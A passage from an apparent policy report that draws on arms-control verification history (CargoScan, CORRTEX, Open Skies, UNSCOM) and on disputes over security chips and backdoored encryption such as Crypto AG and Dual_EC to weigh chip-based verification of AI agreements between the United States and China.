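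Soviet negotiators proposed that American inspectors use approved sensors and imaging devices on any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20. The INF Treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live outside the gate of a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years, but they could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors received the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one and opened Magna only for reciprocity.

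American companies designed and made the scanner, called CargoScan. Bechtel supplied the system, Varian Associates made its X-ray source, and American inspectors ran the scanner. Soviet engineers put up its buildings, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures before scanning could start, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

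The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* reproduces the rules that the two governments signed in December 1989. The rules set the energy of the X-rays, the maximum dose, the width of the beam and the speed of the passing railcar. The scanner was allowed to image only 339 centimetres of the missile's length, around the second stage, and within that length only a strip along the top and another along the bottom. It was not allowed to image the band between them, which was 139 centimetres high. One pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference spanned about 28 pixels.

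The Soviet side could check for itself that the Americans respected these limits:

- Soviet staff fixed radiation detectors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan.
- They could shield the parts of the missile that the Americans had no right to see.
- They could measure the beam with their own equipment and record when it went on and off. The Americans could not switch it on, even for a test, without telling them.
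- If the beam strayed outside the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase the image while Soviet staff watched, and scan again.

The memorandum also protected the factory's schedule. If the scanner broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviet side or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault. Under a wider rule, if the host at either factory established that any monitoring device could perform functions unconnected with the treaty, the inspectors had to take it out of the country, even if no one had used those functions.

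CargoScan was still late, and when the Americans declared it ready in February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about what design details the scan might reveal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), Soviet officials complained that the machine did not exactly match the agreed description.

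On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to move it to the scanner. The two sides put it in a building in the American compound and watched it together for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister, the Americans looked inside, and the railcar left unscanned. Two more railcars left after manual inspections. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days the experts agreed on technical and operating changes. According to an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the changes met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the memorandum. By the end of March the scanner was imaging departing missiles.

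After signing the specification, the two governments disagreed about whether the finished machine matched it. The same question would arise with a chip, and it would be much harder to answer. The treaty survived partly because it also entitled inspectors to look inside eight canisters a year, so they could still identify a missile by eye. Lifflander writes that the Americans classed the incident as an "ambiguity" and not a violation, although opponents in Washington were already using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

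### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later neither country had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to measure the yield of an explosion.

Washington wanted to measure the yield of underground nuclear tests with an American system called CORRTEX. A crew lowers a cable into a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb and sends electrical pulses down it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens the cable, so the pulses return sooner. Engineers use the timing of the pulses to work out how fast the shock wave is spreading, and calculate the yield from that speed. Moscow preferred seismic instruments, the kind used to record earthquakes, which can work far from the test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets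 Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists* reported that many American specialists also considered seismic measurements adequate.

In 1988 the two governments agreed to try both methods on two real explosions, one in each country. Scientists from both sides measured yields on site at the Nevada test in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each team brought and ran its own equipment. The Americans flew theirs in, and a photograph in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen securing a load of 130,000 pounds.

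A cable placed a few metres from a nuclear weapon to measure the size of the explosion might also pick up other information. American negotiators wrote about this concern. A National Archives list of documents and presentations given to the Soviets includes a memo on "JVE Intrusiveness Issues" and a "Preliminary Evaluation of Anti-Intrusion Device".

The 1990 protocol to the treaty, available on the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library site, turned the trial into permanent rules. The host drilled the hole for the cable, and the visitors could install no more than six sensing elements in it. If the visitors planned to record digitally, they had to give the host their recording format and computer program at least ten days before the planned start of installation. They left the host a copy of their surveys of the holes. The host kept exclusive control of the test and did not have to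 delay it if the visitors' equipment failed.

The protocol also protected the visitors' measurement. Only the visitors' equipment could go into the hole, and they kept samples of the material the host used to fill it. Their cables ran to the surface stations through separate channels. Neither side could enter the stations unless the other was watching.

The protocol allowed each country to use its preferred method. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes to the success of the experiments.

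The experiments may deserve less credit than that. On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), but it had championed the system all along. The Martin Center describes the project as a product of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered personal contact with American physicists more important than any monitoring technique. George Connell, an early American commander at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) of his lasting respect for the Soviet officers he worked with. People who took part in a success may overrate the friendships, but they also had the clearest view of how the two sides settled problems the rules did not cover.

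### Radiation detectors and declared data

American inspectors at Soviet missile bases used radiation detectors, not X-ray machines, to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. A memorandum required the two sides to first measure two missiles of each type and open one of each to confirm its type. Both governments signed the results and kept copies. In later inspections, a canister passed if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open it. At every inspection, they also had to open one canister that the inspectors chose, whatever the readings, so the Americans never relied on the detector alone.

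The Soviets could study the American detectors before admitting them:

1. The Americans delivered three devices.
2. The Soviets chose one and bought it. They had 30 days to study it and decide whether to allow the type.
3. They could partly dismantle the other two with American staff present, using methods that did no damage.
4. The Americans tested those two to confirm that the examination had not impaired them.
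5. The devices stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone, and the Americans checked the containers before each inspection.

This arrangement is a small version of opening units at random. If the Americans had altered one of the three devices, the Soviets would have had a one-in-three chance of getting it. If they had altered all three, the Soviets would certainly have had an altered one and a month to find the change. Both sides could also re-examine the stored devices years later, in case someone had altered one after its first examination.

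The memorandum gave the host the benefit of any doubt about inspectors' equipment. If a Soviet escort thought that an instrument could do something unconnected with the treaty, the American team leader could argue for it. If the escort remained unconvinced, the instrument stayed behind and both men recorded their views for their governments. An obstructive host could have used this rule to keep good instruments out.

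The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, also had agreed procedures for examining inspectors' equipment and using radiation detectors. Each side declared the numbers, types and dimensions of its own weapons, and inspectors checked the declarations. *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*, a treaty annex on the Federation of American Scientists site, gave inspectors the right to confirm the declared numbers and types at a site and the absence of anything undeclared. The official analysis on the same site adds that inspectors took measurements at the same points the owner had used for its declaration.

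Verifiers can use very simple instruments when they start from the owner's figures. The U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* begins its list with five 30-metre measuring tapes per team, which give the host no reason to suspect spying. For weighing, the INF memorandum went further. When the host suspended a missile from a scale, it could connect its own scale in line with the inspectors', so that both measured the same load at the same time. Random checks of a chip registry would follow the same pattern. These instruments cannot find missiles that the owner has hidden elsewhere, so both sides still relied on satellites and spies for those.

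### Aircraft cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members, eventually 34, fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. The visiting state normally supplied the aircraft and cameras and operated them with host officials on board, but the host could insist that the visitors use an aircraft the host supplied.

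The Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of optical cameras to about 30 centimetres. Before a new aircraft or sensor entered service, specialists from any member state could examine it on the ground, check its performance in the air and sign a certificate. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft again before each flight. Members could also obtain copies of the pictures, so the overflown country could see what its visitors had photographed.

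In the best-known dispute over equipment, the United States was the host. When Russia began replacing film cameras with digital ones, American military officials and members of Congress objected that the new sensors would collect more useful intelligence. Supporters of the treaty answered that its limit on image sharpness also applied to digital cameras, and that the United States planned the same change for its own aircraft. In September 2018 the American delegation refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but certified it later that month.

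The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. Washington's stated reasons were mainly Russian limits on flights near Kaliningrad and Georgia, not the cameras. American officials had accepted a Russian sensor over their own territory after a joint examination, despite considerable resistance at home. The objectors worried less about a secret function than about how much a sensor could do within the rules. Vaynman's worry about analysis software applies here, because certifying a sensor does not limit what analysts do with the images after the flight.

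### Eavesdropping through the inspectors' equipment in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. UNSCOM placed cameras and other sensors at Iraqi sites and relied heavily on experts lent by governments, including that of the United States. Iraq had no right to choose the equipment, take apart samples of it or monitor anybody in return.

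In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Some of the listening was an agreed effort to find hidden weapons. But the Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence had also secretly added its own equipment to the system that transmitted images from the inspectors' cameras, without telling UNSCOM. These accounts relied on unnamed officials, but they described the abuse Baghdad had long alleged.

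Iraq had already broken with UNSCOM when the reports of spying appeared. It ended its cooperation in October 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were United Nations employees rather than officials on loan from governments. Iraq refused to admit them until November 2002, when it was under threat of invasion. Suspicion of spying was one of several reasons for the refusal; Iraq also wanted economic sanctions lifted.

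The alleged abuse was in how the equipment was run. Testing a camera before installation would not have shown Iraq what technicians later added to the network. The firmware updates and landmark servers in a chip check would give whoever ran them a similar opportunity for abuse.

### What the accepted instruments had in common

| Instrument | Reciprocity | Function | Host's examination | Specification |
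|---|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan | Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah | Length of one missile stage | Before installation and during every scan | Signed in 1989, disputed in 1990 |
| CORRTEX | Soviet measurements in Nevada | Yield of an explosion | Recording format and program in advance | Tried in 1988, agreed in 1990 |
| INF radiation detectors | Soviet inspections of American bases | Comparison with a benchmark | One bought, others partly dismantled | Components listed in the memorandum |
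| Open Skies cameras | Every member could fly | Pictures up to a fixed sharpness | Joint certification and checks before flights | Limits written into the treaty |
| UNSCOM's equipment | None | Monitoring of Iraqi sites | No right to refuse | Imposed by the Security Council |

Reciprocity gave both sides equal rights without requiring them to use identical machines. At Magna the Soviets installed their own television cameras and infrared sensors but no X-ray scanner. The memorandum let them add an imaging system later if its resolution was no better than 10 millimetres. China could likewise ask for Chinese equipment at American data centres without copying Nvidia's.

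Every accepted case met all four conditions, so the cases cannot show which of them a government could do without. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving when the two sides agreed on most of the rules. Iraq's case differed in more than the design of the cameras, because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections. The record does support the weaker claim that reciprocity, a narrow function, prior examination and an agreed specification were enough for two suspicious nuclear powers when both wanted a treaty. China has also accepted some American-built monitoring equipment outside such a treaty, and those cases offer a more direct comparison.

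In nearly all these cases the verifier also supplied and ran the instrument, so the rules dealt mostly with the host's fear of spying. If the United States checked Nvidia chips in China, the verifier's side would again have designed the instrument, although a Chinese company would own and run the chips. If China relied on Nvidia's attestation of chips in Texas, the host's side would have designed it. The nearest precedent for that is the Open Skies rule that let a host provide the aircraft, though visitors could protect themselves by examining the aircraft and its cameras. American and Russian scientists later struggled with the same problem when they built warhead detectors together.

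### A scanner at a gate and a function inside a chip

Baker drew on the history of nuclear agreements to ask whether states could verify rules on AI training with mechanisms built into advanced chips. He compared agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system for each type has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed some violations. The failure to find Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 led governments to strengthen inspections.

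The success of the verification systems Baker describes is encouraging, though some violations may have gone undetected. Those systems also include satellites, spies and radar, so their success is weak evidence about any single instrument. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and American intelligence agencies later detected the Russian cruise missile that led the United States to leave the treaty in 2019.

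Baker then lists what might make governments refuse chip checks: fear of exposing secrets, cost, and a lack of precedents and legal powers. He argues that preparation could make each problem no larger than those nuclear negotiators managed. A data centre's location may be sensitive, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. He concedes that governments are probably less willing to pay such costs for AI while they give its security risks a lower priority.

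His conclusion depends on engineers first developing ways to inspect chips securely without exposing the owner's data. This is the hardest part of the problem when the chip belongs to a rival, and the methods that satisfied Moscow do not transfer easily to that case.

CargoScan stood at the factory gate, and the Soviets knew whenever it was on. At the agreed speed, the permitted part of a missile passed through the beam in roughly 19 to 23 seconds, depending on the frequency of the power supply, and the Soviets could shield the rest of the missile. By contrast, a checking function inside an AI chip shares its silicon and power supply with the processor that handles the owner's data, and it is present whenever the chip runs. The owner cannot shield the processor from the function, or remove the function for study without disabling the chip.

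Such a chip would find it nearly impossible to meet the INF rule against equipment capable of doing something unconnected with the treaty, because a firmware update can change what a chip does. An X-ray source has few other uses. Withdrawing would also be harder. If the INF Treaty had collapsed, the Soviets could have returned the scanner and kept every missile, whereas a Chinese company that no longer trusted the checking function in its processors would have to replace the processors.

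Some accepted instruments came closer to weapons secrets than CargoScan did. The CORRTEX cable ran within metres of a live weapon, which is why the sides discussed intrusiveness at such length. But it monitored only one test of a device that the host had chosen, and the explosion destroyed the device. An AI company, by contrast, would leave its most valuable models on the monitored chips for months.

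Devices outside the chip resemble the old instruments more closely. A tap on a network cable is a separate box, which the host could buy, dismantle, photograph and unplug. Amodo, an engineering firm building a trial system with such taps, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm would benefit from the work it recommends, but the comparison is reasonable. Each country could attach its own devices to one of the other's data centres during a harmless training run, and both could compare the results and look for leaks.

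Monitoring a data centre with a tap would still be harder than monitoring the factory at Votkinsk with a scanner. The factory had one rail line and one road out, and thirty people could watch both. A large data centre has thousands of cables, and they carry the company's secret work.

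## American-built monitoring equipment that China accepted

From about 1980, China let American agencies install monitoring equipment on its territory. Some of it tracked Soviet missile tests, some recorded earthquakes, and some helped Chinese officials account for nuclear material. None of it was meant to check whether China was keeping a promise to the United States, so these cases are limited evidence about an AI treaty.

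### Listening stations in Xinjiang

In June 1981 American officials admitted that the United States and China had been running a secret listening post together in the mountains of Xinjiang, in China's far west. It monitored missile tests at Soviet bases in neighbouring Kazakhstan. Time reported that American technicians had installed the equipment and trained the Chinese who ran it, and after a year came back only occasionally for maintenance. U.S. News & World Report (1981) reported that there were two stations.

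The journalist Jane Perlez later pieced together more about the project, code-named Chestnut. According to NPR Illinois (2022), military transport aircraft flew the equipment to Beijing. About two dozen National Security Agency technicians taught Chinese operators to use the American computers, transmitters and radar. ThePrint, also drawing on Perlez, places the stations at Qitai and Korla and says Americans visited them.

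Officials have admitted that the stations existed, which makes their existence fairly certain, but less is known about the terms of the deal. In 2022 the exact details were still top secret, and the CIA had not answered Perlez's requests for its records. Time could only presume that the Americans picked up data when they visited. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Chinese operators kept everything the antennas recorded, or whether Chinese engineers examined the equipment before switching it on.

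Hecker (2026), a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China had hidden some of its weapons laboratories in the hills for fear of Soviet bombing. The American-built stations in Xinjiang gave China technology, training and probably a better view of Soviet missiles. They also carried a risk, because China's nuclear test site, Lop Nur, was in Xinjiang too, and a hidden function in the equipment could have been used to spy on it. China accepted that risk when both countries feared the Soviet Union.

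Both governments also wanted accurate readings. The Chinese operators had no reason to falsify data on Soviet missile tests, so the United States could let them run the equipment unsupervised.

### A network of earthquake stations

In 1983 the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) and China's State Seismological Bureau agreed to build nine earthquake recording stations in China and a data centre in Beijing. According to Hoffman's *Data Management System for the China Digital Seismograph Network* (1987), the two sides split the costs evenly, and the Americans supplied all the software and bought most of the hardware apart from the seismometers, the sensors that pick up ground movement. The Americans assembled the hardware they bought at their laboratory in Albuquerque. The network was meant to give China a national database for earthquake research and to share the data with scientists around the world,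 according to USGS's *Description and preliminary testing of the CDSN Seismic Sensor Systems* (1985).

Chinese staff operated the system. Seven scientists and engineers trained in Albuquerque in 1984, and two of them also took eight weeks of courses from the computer's manufacturer in Boston. When a station's tape reached the Beijing centre, the operators first made a direct copy, which they sent to the USGS as quickly as possible if the tape came from one of five of the nine stations. They then checked and corrected their own version and combined the data from all nine stations. China therefore held more of the data than the United States, which had supplied most of the equipment, and Chinese staff handled every tape before any American saw it.

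The network depended on American suppliers for years after it was designed. The Beijing centre needed at least 300 megabytes of disk storage, and the USGS wanted to install a sealed 450-megabyte drive but could not get an export licence. It sent two smaller drives with removable disks instead, and these broke down repeatedly in Beijing's winter air, which was thick with coal smoke. By 1987 the restrictions seemed to have eased, and the Americans planned to send the sealed drive.

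American engineers also had trouble getting technical information about the equipment. They needed details of a disk controller to write the software that ran the drives, but the manufacturer would not release them until the engineers signed a confidentiality agreement. So even China's supplier could not freely read the specifications of every part. This was an inconvenience for an earthquake network, but it would be a serious obstacle for a treaty that relied on the host's engineers examining everything.

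The seismic network gained a station at Lhasa, in Tibet, even after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 and Washington's relations with Beijing deteriorated. The station began recording in November 1991, according to FDSN's *LSA Station Instrumentation*, a record kept by the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks. In May of that year, scientists from the two countries met in Beijing to discuss uses of the data. An American grant for the trip, reproduced on Grantome, describes the network as filling a gap in a region with little earlier coverage and as useful to researchers in both countries. FDSN's *CD*, the federation's entry for the whole network, lists its dates as 1986 to 2001.

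American scientists also relied on a Chinese instrument. For the station at Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, FDSN's *WMQ Station Instrumentation* lists a Chinese-made sensor for the short-period data, which capture the fastest vibrations. A faulty reading would have spoiled some research but endangered nobody.

Of all this equipment, the Urumqi station came closest to monitoring China itself. Seismographs detect underground nuclear explosions as well as earthquakes, and China continued nuclear testing in Xinjiang until 1996. The tapes copied for the USGS included Urumqi's. But China had not accepted any limit on underground testing in those years, so the recordings could not have shown a violation.

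### The exchange between nuclear laboratories

Chinese weapons scientists began inviting their American counterparts to visit in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979, visited Lop Nur, walked through the test tunnels and took home pieces of rock for the laboratory to analyse. Scientists need to know the type of rock at a test site to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. A second group visited in 1990. Hecker says that three of its five members worked in or with American intelligence analysis, and that their hosts knew this. The information these visitors gathered later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

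The United States was less open. Chinese weapons officials visiting the American laboratories in 1994 asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, and the Department of Energy refused. Agnew had earlier passed on a Chinese request for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a warhead, and the department refused that too.

Later in 1994 the State Department approved a formal exchange between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), who managed the project at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Each side contributed to the work, and no American money went to China. The main project was a demonstration of how to protect and account for nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing. Prindle,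 writing before the demonstration, expected it in July 1998, but Hecker dates it to June.

The demonstration took place in a vault-like room. China supplied the room, the nuclear material in it and the detectors that measured the material. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software for measurement and record-keeping. Scientists from both countries had written the specifications together beforehand. The demonstration that week let Chinese officials and nuclear managers see how such parts fit together in one system.

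The system checked that nobody stole Chinese material, but it did not show Washington whether China was producing more. In May 1998, a senior manager at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, said his institute could work only on protecting domestic material. China gained modern methods for guarding its stocks. Its nuclear sites had reportedly kept paper ledgers until the late 1980s, according to *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch, 2002). The Americans gained contacts inside a weapons complex they otherwise knew mostly from intelligence.

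The next projects would have moved closer to verification. Sandia and the Chinese weapons academy planned to begin work in November 1998 on a system for tracking shipments of nuclear material remotely. The Chinese civilian institute suggested installing remote monitors at one of its own small neutron generators to demonstrate how one might watch the production of material for weapons.

Events in Washington stopped the exchange. A House committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 it also began investigating suspected spying at the weapons laboratories, after a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held details of the most modern American submarine warhead. The committee's report concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach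 at Los Alamos, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

All contacts under the exchange ended after the Cox Report, although Busch notes that the exchange was cleared in the espionage scandal. In 2002 nobody in the American government had authority to restart it. A specialist on China's nuclear arms was still calling for its return in 2014, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Civilian work recovered sooner. In 2005 the two countries held another week-long demonstration at the same institute, with jointly designed hardware and software for a storage facility, according to SpaceWar's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The two militaries had no nuclear relationship at the time.

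Washington's fear of Chinese spying ended the programme. Hecker blames American politics for the collapse, but he is not neutral, since he led Los Alamos and championed the exchange. Busch also wanted it revived. Neither suggests that Beijing objected to the American sensors or software.

### Operating the equipment and benefiting from it

These cases are consistent with the idea that China accepts a foreign instrument if Chinese staff operate it and China benefits from it. Chinese operators ran the listening stations and the earthquake network, and a Chinese institute hosted the 1998 system. In return, China received intelligence equipment, a national database and better protection for its nuclear material.

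Reciprocity and the use of China's own data were not always enough to secure its cooperation. In 1996, two Chinese institutions turned down American scientists' proposal for a joint study of seismic signals from mining in both countries, which would have helped analysts tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese weapons academy said the work was outside its remit. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had analysed China's nuclear tests, feared accidentally revealing how powerful the past explosions had been.

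China did not guard its secrets consistently. It had already let American intelligence specialists into the tunnels at Lop Nur, perhaps because the officials who arranged those visits thought contact with American scientists was worth the exposure. They still kept some things back. Hecker learned years later that China had carried out a nuclear test the same week he visited its weapons academy in October 1994.

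A larger difficulty is that an AI treaty would give the Chinese operators a reason to cheat. If an American counter in a Chinese data centre showed too many chips, its operators would have to report the violation. The USGS could accept tapes copied by Chinese staff because nobody gained by inventing an earthquake, but the United States could not accept a chip count on the same terms. Signed readings would stop the operators from changing the number unnoticed, but the operators could still leave a building out of the count.

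China would also benefit differently from equipment installed under the treaty. The earthquake network produced data that Chinese scientists wanted, whatever the Americans did with their copies. A chip counter in China would give Beijing only a count of its own chips. China would benefit from American restraint and a matching count from data centres in the United States, so the counter in China would be worth having only as long as Beijing believed the American count.

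When outsiders checked China's own nuclear activities, they did so through an international body. By 2002 China had placed a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. As a recognised nuclear weapon state, it was not obliged to do so and could exclude its military sites. China also signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Northwest Institute took charge of installing the treaty's monitoring technology in China. Although the institute had refused to share mining signals with American laboratories, it was thus prepared to run sensors for a worldwide system that would monitor China as well as other countries.

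China also has less to gain from accepting an American instrument than it did in 1983, when one brought training and new technology with it. In Hecker's account, China was a latecomer in the 1970s, eager to learn from American laboratories, and now has some of the most modern nuclear research facilities in the world. Its engineers can build their own seismographs, detectors and computers.

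## How states have treated each other's encryption, security chips and network equipment

Disputes over commercial technology give a longer record than treaties do of states deciding whether to rely on a rival's design. In 2006, for example, China began work on its own computer security chip because it did not want to have to trust the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that American companies were putting into personal computers. Companies had money at stake in most of these disputes, so a refusal does not always mean that a government feared spying.

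### The Trusted Platform Module and its Chinese counterpart

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) produces signed fingerprints of the software on a whole computer, as attestation does for an AI chip. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association led by American firms, writes the TPM specification. The group announced that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had published version 1.2 as an international standard (Trusted Computing Group, 2009).

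Version 1.2 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) standard required chips to fingerprint software with SHA-1 and sign reports with RSA, and a buyer who distrusted either algorithm could not replace it. Anyone who broke SHA-1 could write a malicious program that passed for an approved one, and anyone who broke RSA could forge the chip's reports.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, traces China's alternative to the Trusted Platform Module to a cryptography group that the country set up in 2006 "for security concerns". By December 2007 China had issued specifications for its own Trusted Cryptography Module, or TCM, according to an American embassy cable hosted by WikiLeaks (2008). The TCM does much the same job with Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for digital fingerprints and SM4 for encrypting data. The cable also describes rules that steered buyers towards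 approved products. Foreign companies had to register the encryption products they used in China, and government offices could buy equipment for national security purposes only from an official catalogue.

TPM 2.0 replaced the fixed algorithms with a list, from which manufacturers build in those their customers need. Commands to the chip specify an algorithm by its identifying number. The list includes the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4, so a Chinese ministry could use a TPM 2.0 chip that hashes data with SM3 and signs with SM2, while an American bank sent the same commands to a chip using SHA-256 and RSA. Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced that China had voted to approve the new version as an international standard. The group also records that Huawei joined its board of directors.

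The change answered the objection to foreign algorithms but did not affect who makes the chip, certifies its key or writes its firmware, and China kept its own module. A Chinese industry standard, *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), still builds on the TCM and SM2. In July 2025 China's standards agency planned to revise its trusted computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology*. SESEC describes a recent argument over a draft standard that would have made the TCM compulsory. The drafters eventually made it optional, so foreign manufacturers kept a way into the market.

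An AI chip could offer the same choice of algorithms. Beijing would then have no reason to fear a weak American cipher inside Nvidia's attestation, but it would still have to trust Nvidia's root key.

### Crypto AG, Dual_EC and the Clipper chip

American agencies have weakened or tried to control commercial encryption, and people cite the best-known cases whenever someone proposes a new American security chip.

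Swissinfo reports that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the company exported devices whose encryption an agency could break with realistic effort, according to a summary translated in Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* describes the first manipulation, which involved a 1952 machine so good that American intelligence had a special manual produced to give certain customers codes that were easy to crack. Taking the machine apart would not have revealed this weakness, because it came from the manual.

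Buyers had trusted Crypto AG partly because Switzerland is neutral. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and could not establish who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since 1993 but told no minister, and it used its knowledge of the weak algorithms to read other countries' messages. Designers of chip checks sometimes propose that a neutral operator run the servers or hold the keys. The Swiss case suggests that rivals would want to know what the neutral country's intelligence service stood to gain.

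The inquiry concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Crypto AG had supplied Swiss officials with secure machines, and the committee thought it important that the officials could inspect the devices and influence their design. It considered this possible only with companies that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. But buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security, as another Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold insecure devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, before the defence ministry noticed some time between 2002 and 2008.

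Dual_EC was a method of generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, note that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, designed it and that ISO adopted it in November 2005. Its weakness is simple enough to follow. The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points one can add together, so that 3Q means Q + Q + Q. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator holds a secret number s and does two things:

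1. It computes sQ and publishes most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits, as its random output.
2. It computes sP and keeps that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret.

Suppose the designer picked the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point sQ, and multiply it by d:

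d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret, so the eavesdropper can predict all its later output. The eavesdropper needs only a little more output to tell which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

The complete design of Dual_EC, a random number generator, was public, including its constants P and Q. But reading the design could not reveal whether someone held d, the secret number relating P to Q that would let its holder predict the generator's output. Cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, most of them concluded that the NSA had planned the backdoor, and the American standards agency withdrew Dual_EC the next year. The usual precaution is to derive such constants in public, for example by running a well-known phrase through a hash function, so that nobody can choose them to fit a secret.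 Two rivals sharing a verification mechanism would need to derive every fixed number in it this way.

In 1993 the American government openly proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held the keys needed to decrypt them. The algorithm was classified. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could make the chip accept a false version of the field that officials needed to recover a call's key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. The government abandoned the programme after fierce opposition.

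Critics of the Chip Security Act, the American bill on chip tracking, call it a second Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies on its advocacy page *The Chip Security Act* that location checks need no new hardware, cannot read the owner's data, and would run openly under the companies' control. A foreign owner who already worries about firmware updates may not be reassured that the checks need no new hardware.

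### Why ISO refused the NSA's ciphers

Simon and Speck are two families of ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for small, cheap devices such as radio tags. The United States proposed them to ISO in the autumn of 2014. In the first round of comments, Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, objected.

One of the NSA's experts had also worked on the Dual_EC standard. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, she called it the "elephant in the room" and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on, according to participants who later wrote down the exchange from memory.

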